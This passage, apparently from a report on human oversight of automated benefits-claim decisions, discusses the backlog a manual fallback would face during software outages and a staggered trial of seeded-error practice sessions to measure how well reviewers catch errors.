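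The office must also know what it can do while the software is off. Gaube and colleagues note that many air traffic control organisations have a basic backup that does just enough to land every aircraft. The benefits office has no backup that can handle every claim. Eight people deciding claims by hand at 20 minutes each can handle 160 of the 600 that arrive every day, so after five days 2,200 claims would be waiting. The office therefore needs to list in advance the claims that can't wait, beginning with those from families about to miss their rent.

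Practice and test claims take about 330 minutes a day, or most of one reviewer's time. Since nobody knows how much this improves oversight, the office could start the unaided sessions with half the team and add the rest six months later. By then, the two halves would have seen about 1,500 seeded errors in total, enough that a gap of five percentage points in their catch rates would reflect more than which claims they happened to get. But with only four or five people in each half, one unusually good reviewer might still cause the gap. The office should therefore also compare each reviewer's results with her own earlier ones.
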